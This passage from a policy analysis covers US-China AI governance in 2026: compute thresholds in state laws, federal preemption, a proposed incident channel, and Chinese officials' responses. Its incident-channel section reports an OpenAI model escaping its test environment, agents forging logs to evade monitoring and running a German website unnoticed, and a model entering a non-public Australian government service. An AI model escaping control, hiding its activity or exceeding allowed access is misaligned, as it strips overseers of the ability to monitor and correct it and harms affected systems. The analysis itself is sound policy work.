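| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 154 billion (assumed) | 30 trillion (assumed) | 2.8 × 10^25 | 28% |
| GLM-5.5 (planned) | 3 trillion | 165 billion (assumed) | 30 trillion (assumed) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |

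GLM-5.4 would fall below the threshold even if these assumptions were off by a factor of ten. Kimi K3 is a less certain case. Both laws also count the computing used for later training, which the formula leaves out and which has become a much larger part of training overall. If Moonshot had trained K3 on 60 trillion tokens and then used as much computing again for post-training, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Moonshot presumably knows the real figure, but outsiders can't work it out reliably.

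This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to learn about dangerous models. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and it is probably about the same size as GLM-5.4, so it would fall well below the thresholds in both laws. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Distillation further reduces the computing a developer needs, and the laws count only the developer's own computing, not what was used to train the model it learned from. As a side effect, American chip controls make Chinese models more likely to stay below the threshold for California's law, because they limit how much computing Chinese companies can get.

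California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The statute also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover GLM-5.3, but developers would have to test their models to find out whether the law applied. A lower computing threshold would be simpler but would also cover many harmless models.

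### Revenue and the reach of the courts

If a Chinese model did cross the threshold, the heavier duties would depend on its developer's revenue. Alibaba and Tencent are far above the $500 million line. Younger companies are harder to place because a high valuation, like the $50 billion or so at which Moonshot recently raised money, doesn't mean high revenue. The rule on affiliates could matter for DeepSeek, because California would also count the revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund controlled by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A developer below the revenue line would still have to publish the short report and report critical incidents, but wouldn't have to publish a framework or the results of its risk assessments.

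New York's law covers models that are developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Read literally, this would include a copy of Kimi that a bank runs on its own machines in Manhattan. But an American court generally has jurisdiction over a foreign company only if the company itself has some connection with the state. Selling access to a hosted model there would probably be enough, but it is much less clear whether posting a model online for anyone to download would be.

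A state that won its case would still have to collect the penalty. Alibaba is listed in New York and has a cloud business in the United States, so it has assets to lose and investors to reassure. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less there, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to collect a penalty for California. A $1 million penalty would also be only 0.002% of the value of a company worth $50 billion. The laws would therefore put the most pressure on the Chinese companies that already have the strongest commercial reasons to behave well abroad.

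It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has filed anything under SB 53. A framework would be on the company's website, but an incident report could exist without the public knowing. Nobody has yet had to file in New York. If the estimates above are roughly right, a missing Chinese filing would usually mean that the law didn't apply, so it would be a mistake to treat it as defiance.

### Federal attempts to override the states

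Neither law has lost any legal force so far, though the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled.

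The administration has been more successful at stopping new laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same computing threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state senate's leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. The administration reasonably argues for a single national standard instead of many state ones. But Congress has not passed one, and the White House is resisting disclosure requirements at home while Bessent asks China for more transparency.

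The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California and New York laws. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of changes that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text isn't public yet and that the bill covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. A federal law with that threshold would have the same gap for Chinese models as the state laws do.

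Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a stronger September draft from Senate negotiators would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking care to avoid harm and let the government block unsafe models. The power to block models could affect a Chinese company that sells a hosted model to Americans, and might give it a reason to show its test results. Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) covered the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

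### Pressure through American users

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems, along with other companies' products and services developed using DeepSeek, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The order has a decent security argument behind it, since CAISI had easily hijacked agents built on an earlier DeepSeek model. But it can't stop a criminal from downloading DeepSeek's models. The order also gives DeepSeek no reason to be more open unless the department explains what the company could disclose or fix to get the ban lifted.

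The order raises a practical problem for the agencies' suppliers, who may not know which model is inside the software they buy. The same problem recurs throughout the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published with the House homeland security committee on 20 November. It describes an investigation, begun in April, into how American companies acquire Chinese open-weight models, how developers trained those models, and whether American alternatives are good enough. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

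The report has five findings. Americans already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and their use is hard to track. The models spread because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Much of their progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. The Chinese state encourages their distribution to make other countries dependent. The risks are growing, and the models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

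The evidence from companies supports the first two findings well. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, where one of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

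In their foreword, the two chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose telephone equipment spread through small American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is useful on the cost of removing a model, since companies build their systems around it, and on the difficulty of tracing one, since anyone can rename a model and put it inside another product. It is weaker on security, because a downloaded model keeps working without any contact with its developer, whereas equipment can depend on its maker for maintenance and updates.

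The House Homeland Security Committee lists five headings for the committees' recommendations: building an American alternative, knowing "what is running", sharing information on threats, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. None of the headings mentions disclosure by Chinese developers.

Requiring American companies to disclose which Chinese models they use would fit the second of those headings. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists disclosure requirements among the ideas officials have floated, along with import restrictions, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and an emergency declaration that would let the president restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models. If someone found a hidden weakness in a version of Qwen, a disclosure rule would let the government warn everyone running it. But the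 information would come from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and it would reveal nothing about how Alibaba tests its models. The rule might also act as an unofficial ban if companies expected public criticism for using Chinese models.

### What would give Chinese developers a reason to disclose more?

Developers are most likely to disclose information if they get something in return. The United States could let federal suppliers, banks and hospitals use a model from any country if its developer has published specified safety tests and let outsiders check them. An outright ban removes this incentive, because publishing tests would not get the developer back into the market.

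This could have only a limited effect, because Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing, and losing them would cost Alibaba very little money directly. The threat of losing users would matter more for hosted models, which people pay for, and it may come to matter for open-weight ones. The House committees found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. American businesses' demands for test results will have more influence once they pay a Chinese company for its models.

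Access to computing power would give the US more leverage. Under November's chip rule, Chinese companies need licences to use large amounts of it in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The Commerce Department could in principle offer licences to companies that publish credible tests, which would give Moonshot a strong reason to publish them. Nobody in the administration seems to have proposed this. It would also conflict with the main purpose of the controls, which is to hold back Chinese competitors whether or not they publish safety reports.

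The government can also produce some of the missing information itself. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. If the weights are public, the department can do this without the developer's cooperation. The deadline looks too short, though. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, and a rushed test could easily underestimate a model that needs careful setup to perform at its best. A preliminary result within days and a full one within a month would be more realistic.

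CAISI would have to publish consistently for this to work. In August Khanna complained to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

Government testing works best on open-weight models. If more Chinese companies withhold their weights, as some American officials want, the United States will depend more on what those companies choose to disclose.

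## How would the incident channel work?

The two governments have agreed that the channel should exist but have published almost nothing else about it, so nobody outside them can yet say how it would work. As described so far, it would be most useful for accidents with hosted models, because the developer can find out what its own agents did. It would be much less useful against criminals who download models, the danger American officials stress most.

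### What the two governments have said

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States made a proposal in New York on 20 September for each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports a broader scope, covering incidents that are shared threats or relate to shared goals. Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication, well short of a treaty. The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to Phoenix Television in Hong Kong.

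Both governments confirmed the channel in writing after the Washington summit. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define what would count as an incident. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that the two sides would set up a channel for "AI-related incidents". The ministry did not say who would run it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. That appears to be a separate project.

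EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government appears to have published further terms since, although UDN reported that the round of talks planned for 27 November would work out cooperation in more detail.

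The phrase "its own models" suggests that the country where a model was made should give the warning. That is sensible if an American lab loses control of its agents, but it fits the attacks on South Korean banks badly. The victims were in a third country, and if the attacker used a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek and the Chinese government may not have known about the attacks.

### What is unsettled

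At least five things are open:

- **What counts as an incident.** "National security event", "serious incident" and "AI-related incident" could cover very different numbers of cases. It is also unclear whether a near miss counts, or an attack by criminals who merely used a model.
- **Who sends and receives warnings.** Neither government has named an office or said whether anyone would be on duty at night.
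- **How fast a warning must come.** Bessent's "swiftly" is the only public indication.
- **What the receiver may do with the information.** There is no published promise to keep it confidential, or to refrain from using it for sanctions or hacking.
- **Whether companies take part.** They would usually have the facts first, but they have no announced role.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the lack of criteria is itself dangerous. Unless the two countries agree on what deserves a warning and how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more optimistic. He told The Straits Times that contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, and that the two countries wouldn't need to trust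 each other first.

The channel may be hard to staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. CAISI knows the most about testing models but has no power over developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence and strong technical skills, but it also conducts cyber operations, which makes it an awkward place to admit an incident. The Treasury leads the talks but has a small staff and little background in AI. In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security services and the armed forces could all claim the role, and no agency is clearly in charge of assessing frontier risks.

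### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

A warning has to pass through six steps to be useful. Somebody detects the incident, the company tells its government, officials decide to notify the other country, they send a message, the receiver authenticates it, and the receiver responds. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case for examining these steps, although there seems to be no dated public timeline of who knew what.

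The first chance to use the channel came when an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment. OpenAI was best placed to give a warning. It could have been a short message that a model with hacking skills was loose and its developer was trying to stop it. But the agents forged logs to hide what they were doing, and TNW reports that no monitoring system caught them, so nobody could have sent a warning through the channel at that point.

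Hugging Face's staff found the intrusion and fought it. They were in a position to report a large automated attack, but a victim often can't tell whether the attack comes from runaway agents, criminals or a foreign state. A useful channel would accept a warning at this stage, with the cause marked as unknown.

The warning would probably have stalled next between the company and the government. No general federal law required OpenAI to tell Washington about a runaway agent, and California's reporting law probably didn't cover the breach. After this and a similar incident on a German website, OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission, but the Commission couldn't use the channel.

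If the company had told the Treasury promptly, officials would have had to decide whether the incident concerned China. Hugging Face is an American company, so the attack could easily have looked like a domestic matter. But developers in many countries, including China, publish models there, and intruders who could alter those files might have spread malicious code widely. That seems a good enough reason to notify China, but no published criterion establishes this, and notifying would have meant admitting that a leading American lab had lost control of its agents.

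The message could be short. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which one side could use to tell the other whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. In the Hugging Face case, it would also have been useful to include the start time, the servers the agents were using, how others could recognise the agents, and whether OpenAI had stopped them. An explanation of how the agents got in would have helped defenders most, but would also have been the most sensitive part.

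Authentication would need more care than on an ordinary hotline, because AI agents that can forge logs might also forge a warning or plant false evidence that an honest official passes on. The two governments would need to exchange encryption keys in advance, test the line regularly, and have a second way to confirm a message. A genuine message could still contain wrong facts, so the sender should state how sure they are of each one.

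Finally, somebody in China would have to warn companies, check recent downloads, block the agents' servers and send back anything they found. American delegates have told senior Chinese officials not to rely on the national internet firewall for this. One person familiar with those talks told Nikkei that the leadership seemed "overly confident" in the firewall, TNW reports.

A warning could realistically have been sent after Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion, and again after someone traced it to OpenAI's agents. The channel covers only the later steps. Better monitoring by OpenAI and a duty to report to a federal agency would have made more difference in July than a channel to Beijing.

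A different accident makes a stronger case for the channel. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, investigators there might have traced the intrusion to a major American company and suspected espionage. A quick message from Washington could have prevented that suspicion, if Chinese officials believed it.

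Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang warn that interference with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wants a military line because a channel between trade officials would be too slow. Sisson also wants only people to have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on these networks, so that fewer incidents need explaining.

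### Lessons from earlier agreements

The United States has several decades of experience with warning agreements, mostly with the Soviet Union. Four are close enough to be instructive:

| Agreement | What calls for a message | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident, such as a possible nuclear detonation, that could lead to nuclear war | Immediately |
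| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" |
| US-Soviet missile-launch agreement, 1988 | A planned launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before |
| US-China cybercrime hotline, 2015 | Problems that arise when one country asks the other for help with a cybercrime case | None fixed |

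The 1971 US-Soviet agreement is probably the best model for the wording. It covers unexplained incidents, so a government can send a warning before it knows what happened. It also obliges the country whose weapon is involved to try to make the weapon harmless. An AI version could require a government to report a runaway agent and have it shut down. The two countries already had a hotline, set up in 1963, which carried written text to reduce misunderstandings. Operators tested it every hour.

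The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. The convention lists what a notice should contain, including the time, place, likely cause and expected course of the accident, and lets a government provide information in confidence. The United States and China have both joined it. Hiding a nuclear accident rarely works for long because neighbouring countries can measure the radiation themselves. But an escaped agent may leave no trace that foreigners can recognise, which makes concealment more tempting.

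Missile notices have worked well partly because a planned launch is easy to define, involves no admission of fault and will be visible to satellites anyway. China is not a party to the 1988 agreement, but it gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. An AI equivalent might be advance notice of large tests of hacking agents with internet access. That would be easier to agree on than accident reports, though labs would dislike revealing when they test.

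The 2015 hotline is the least encouraging precedent. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on it together with regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, and officials then had to work out its procedures. The successor talks met in October 2017 and lapsed as relations worsened. The AI talks held in Geneva in 2024 also lapsed. Asia Society says this happened because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, without institutions that could keep them going. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the American team in Geneva as technical and blames a mismatch with China's political delegation. Either way, a channel that depends on Bessent's relationship with He Lifeng could easily end when one of them leaves.

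An incident channel also needs someone to answer it. The Straits Times recalls that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls went unanswered for hours after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in 2001. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials often need approval from the party leadership before they can say anything in a crisis, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. A duty officer with standing permission to receive a technical notice, without discussing blame, might solve this problem, which more phones won't.

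Crisis channels with the Soviet Union have a better record. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the United States used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and that in 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Staffed offices with a routine can also take on new dangers as they appear, as when the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. Such measures are voluntary, though, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a separate European agreement.

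### Reasons to stay silent

A government that sends a warning admits a failure, and the other side may use the admission against it. A rough way to think about the choice is that a warning is worth sending when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the other government would otherwise notice the incident and take it for an attack, L is the damage from that mistake, and C is the cost of disclosure. If a mistaken retaliation would cost 50 times as much as the disclosure, then p has to exceed 2%. (This assumes that the warning would be believed.)

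On this reasoning, governments will report incidents that the other side is likely to discover and misread. They will rarely report near misses, where p is close to zero, although near misses are often the best source of lessons. Raising p is difficult, so an agreement has to work mainly by lowering C.

Much of C is the blame a country could face for reporting an incident. Chinese officials have watched the United States remove DeepSeek from government systems and tighten chip controls, and might reasonably expect it to use an admitted accident to justify the next restriction. The United States, meanwhile, would probably have to send most of the early warnings, because the known serious cases of runaway agents involve American models. If China sent none in return, Congress would ask whether China was concealing incidents or just had fewer to report, and American officials could not tell from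 the channel.

The information is also useful to attackers. If a notice explains how an agent entered a network, attackers can use the same method until the owner repairs the flaw. Both governments conduct cyber espionage and have reasons to collect flaws that others don't know about. The American government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

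Leaving the entry method out of the first message would remove much of this danger. The sender could describe the agents' behaviour and list the servers to block, then disclose the flaw they used once a fix existed. The warning would be less useful for a few days, but each side would probably be much more willing to send it. A written promise not to use notices as grounds for sanctions would also help, though neither side could easily enforce it.

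### What companies in China must report

China is better prepared than the United States to get incident reports from companies to the government. Under national rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, which has one more hour to pass the worst cases to the national regulator. Chinese officials could therefore know about a major breach within about five hours, while California's law usually allows 15 days.

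The rules have gaps of their own. They cover harm to networks and data, and the duty to report seems to fall on whoever operates the damaged network. If an agent escaped from a Chinese lab and broke into a foreign company, the lab might not have to report it. The thresholds are also high. A data breach must be reported if it affects more than one million people, far more than the South Korean bank attacks did, or if it qualifies on other grounds.

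Software flaws fall under separate rules from 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the affected product. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. An engineer there had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used American-maintained program, and the company had told the maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

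These rules make it much harder to carry out the American idea that labs should share threat information directly. A Chinese lab that sent OpenAI an unpublished flaw in someone else's software could be breaking the law, so such warnings would probably have to go through the state. The rules also give American companies a reason to withhold information. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the flaws the ministry collects reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, which carries out hacking abroad. If an American company reported a flaw to a Chinese developer, Chinese intelligence could learn of it two days later.

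### Proposals that go further

Craig Mundie's plan for real-time monitoring of AI agents addresses the step that failed first in July. He doesn't appear to have explained publicly who would do the monitoring or see the data. Almost no one would accept showing the Chinese government what American customers do with their agents, or showing the US government what Chinese customers do with theirs.

In a workable version, providers in each country would watch for warning signs, such as agents copying themselves to new servers or scanning other people's networks. They would send alerts across the border but keep the underlying data in their own country. That could have shortened the two months that OpenAI agents spent running the German website before outside researchers noticed. The channel would do little about someone running GLM-5.3 on private servers, unless the companies that rent out computing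 power took part. Providers would also need records that agents can't alter, because agents could forge logs to deceive them.

In July, before the channel existed, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for a more limited arrangement, with regular exchanges between technical experts, no bargaining, and perhaps a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happened. They thought it premature to seek the crisis mechanism suggested by the analyst Paul Triolo, with red lines for cyber operations and biosecurity. Their approach seems more realistic for the first year. It would also let the two sides practise on minor cases, and an exercise with an invented incident would quickly show whether anyone answers. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent sees room for later protocols on how to respond to such threats.

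The heads of two American labs called for much broader cooperation at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for fast, shared incident reporting, and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

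The United States and China have started with a small version of Amodei's last step. That order is defensible, because a warning can be useful without verification, while a ban that nobody can check may give false comfort. Both men run companies that would have to do much of the reporting, and they could begin without a treaty by publishing a common format for incident reports and committing to tell their own government within hours.

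A global system would also conflict with American policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China wants the United Nations to play the central role. But the incidents of 2026 affected a website in Germany, a government service in Australia and banks in South Korea, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned any of those countries.

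## How do Chinese officials answer?

Chinese officials deny the accusations of theft, object to limits on technology, and agree to talk. They have said almost nothing in public about building safeguards into open-weight models, the request that would affect Chinese developers most. Their warnings about AI have become much more serious, and in November the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that mentions a possible threat to human survival. But those warnings are mostly about AI escaping control and about American models, so they only partly overlap with the American fear that criminals will misuse models they download.

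### Denials, countercharges and a threat

Chinese officials respond most angrily on distillation. On 22 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that secretly distilled American models on an industrial scale (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He also threatened to put such firms on the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology.

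The commerce ministry replied five days later with a statement that combined nearly every kind of answer. Its spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and charged the United States with "AI hegemony" and a double standard, saying that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation too. China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed its interests, the spokesperson said, before asking for more dialogue, according to *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The report mentions no specific countermeasure, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the threat.

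On 9 September, the day after three American security agencies published their advisory on distillation, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry again called the claims groundless, but added that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry", as WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports.

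The ministry's two points are compatible, but the second makes the first less convincing. The Americans complained about hidden accounts and broken terms of use, and "everyone distils" doesn't address that complaint or the separate safety requests.

### What Guo Jiakun said about the dangers

Chinese officials had to say more about safety itself in mid-September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of frontier models. On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about these calls and Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) gives the official English version of his answer, in which he condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

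That makes him sound dismissive of the dangers of AI, but in the Chinese transcript that Sina republished, he objected more narrowly to people spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). Given the question, he probably meant claims that China is a threat.

His answer the next day fits that reading. A Bloomberg reporter asked him to expand on his remarks and explain how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. Guo replied that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He said China took AI's risks seriously and wanted to prevent misuse. He also pointed to the new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He didn't mention biological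 weapons or downloadable models.

A reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman directly about one of the main American worries, and he gave a general answer. The ministry's spokespeople answer most questions this way, so his reply isn't good evidence that the government has no view.

State newspapers were much harsher. A China Daily editorial called the three executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Because the state controls both papers, these editorials show which arguments the authorities are happy to see in print, but they don't commit the government to anything. China Daily's objection that "a global AI-safety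 framework that excludes China is not quite global" is reasonable, because an agreement among three American companies would not cover new models from Chinese developers such as Z.ai.

### Offers to cooperate

The warmest official answer came after Xi's visit to Washington, in an interview with Ambassador Xie Feng that Newsweek published on 30 September. Xie said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race. He expected the November talks to help prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). The word "jointly" is probably important, because Xie was offering guardrails that both countries would adopt, not accepting ones that the United States asks Chinese companies to add.

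Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also reports that a spokesperson said at the end of September that China was willing to continue exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue. Two weeks earlier, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, had told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Cui no longer speaks for the government, though former ambassadors rarely depart far from its position at official conferences.

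### The missing reply on open-weight models

As of early December, no Chinese official appears to have publicly answered the request for safeguards on open-weight models. Xie came closest when he defended openness in general. "Facts have proven that open source and openness do not create insecurity," he told Newsweek. He cited the July attack on Hugging Face, saying a Chinese open-weight model "came to the rescue" after an American one escaped.

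The example is real but proves less than Xie claimed. It is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but it can't rule out that they also help attackers, and the intruder in the South Korean banks used two open models. Xie also treated the choice as between open and closed models, and didn't discuss measures in between, such as removing hacking ability before release or giving defenders a head start.

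One plausible reason for the silence is that American officials may never have made the request formally. The public knows only of one anonymously sourced proposal, Bessent's remarks on test methods, and Khanna's letters to companies. Chinese officials can hardly reject a demand that nobody has put to them in writing, and they have little reason to raise it themselves.

Open models are also central to what China offers other countries. If Chinese officials agreed that publishing weights was dangerous, they would weaken their best argument to governments in Africa or Southeast Asia.

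Some officials may see the danger in the closed American model instead. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed closed-source ecosystems among the means by which "relevant countries" hold back others' technology, according to an extract of his essay on the financial site JRJ. Chinese officials will still discuss the risks of open software when the possible victims are Chinese. Chen criticised an open-source agent tool nicknamed "Lobster" because outsiders could take remote control of it and users' private data could leak.

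### What Beijing accepts and refuses

| Subject | Public position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Accepts | Written results of the September summit |
| Incident channel | Accepts, with the terms still open | Written results of the September summit |
| Human control of AI | Accepts in general terms | Xi in Washington; the foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | No clear public answer | Bessent announced it as an American expectation |
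| Safeguards on open-weight models | No public answer | Xie defended openness in general |
| Slower frontier development | Cool towards the American appeals, but no explicit refusal | Guo's answers in September |
| Safety rules that one country or a few companies write | Refuses | Guo on 15 September |
| Limits on access to chips and other technology | Refuses | Repeated statements by both ministries |

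The commitments China has accepted so far bind both governments equally and require nothing of Chinese companies. Human control is an especially easy promise because neither Xi nor his foreign ministry has publicly defined it. So far, only Bessent has said that China agreed to the stricter version, human control over military decisions.

The talks still had some value, because the two presidents acknowledged that AI poses risks to both countries. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said before the September summit that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", and that the presidents only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging those risks.

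Chinese officials' position on slowing AI development is less firm than the editorials suggest. Guo attacked how Amodei argued for a slowdown, but didn't say that China would never accept one. The Chinese government has also delayed products before. CNA reports that in 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI. Since early 2026, though, officials have focused mainly on getting AI used in every industry, and no senior official has publicly proposed a pause.

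Chinese officials seem inflexible on technology limits. The foreign ministry's Lin Jian said on 16 July that China opposed "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks the obvious question in Beijing is what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants help with the safety of frontier models while denying China the computing power to build them.

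China hasn't made removing chip controls a condition for everything. It agreed to the dialogue and the channel while the controls were in place, and Xi still met Trump just after they were tightened in November. China may well demand more in return for steps that would burden Chinese developers more, such as joint testing.

### The Chinese alternative

Beijing proposes discussing the issue in a broader international forum instead. Guo said on 15 September that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the "main channel". Xi had made the same case in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for open development, safe and controllable AI, exchange between civilisations, and a fairer system of global governance.

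The new institution in this plan is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was established in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after China proposed it. The fullest recent account of its role is a 16 November essay by Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing calls the organisation China's response to the wishes of developing countries, and wants it to work alongside the UN to bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. The essay does not describe any power to test models, inspect developers or punish anyone. As described, the organisation would be a forum for coordination and aid, without authority over developers such as Moonshot or OpenAI.

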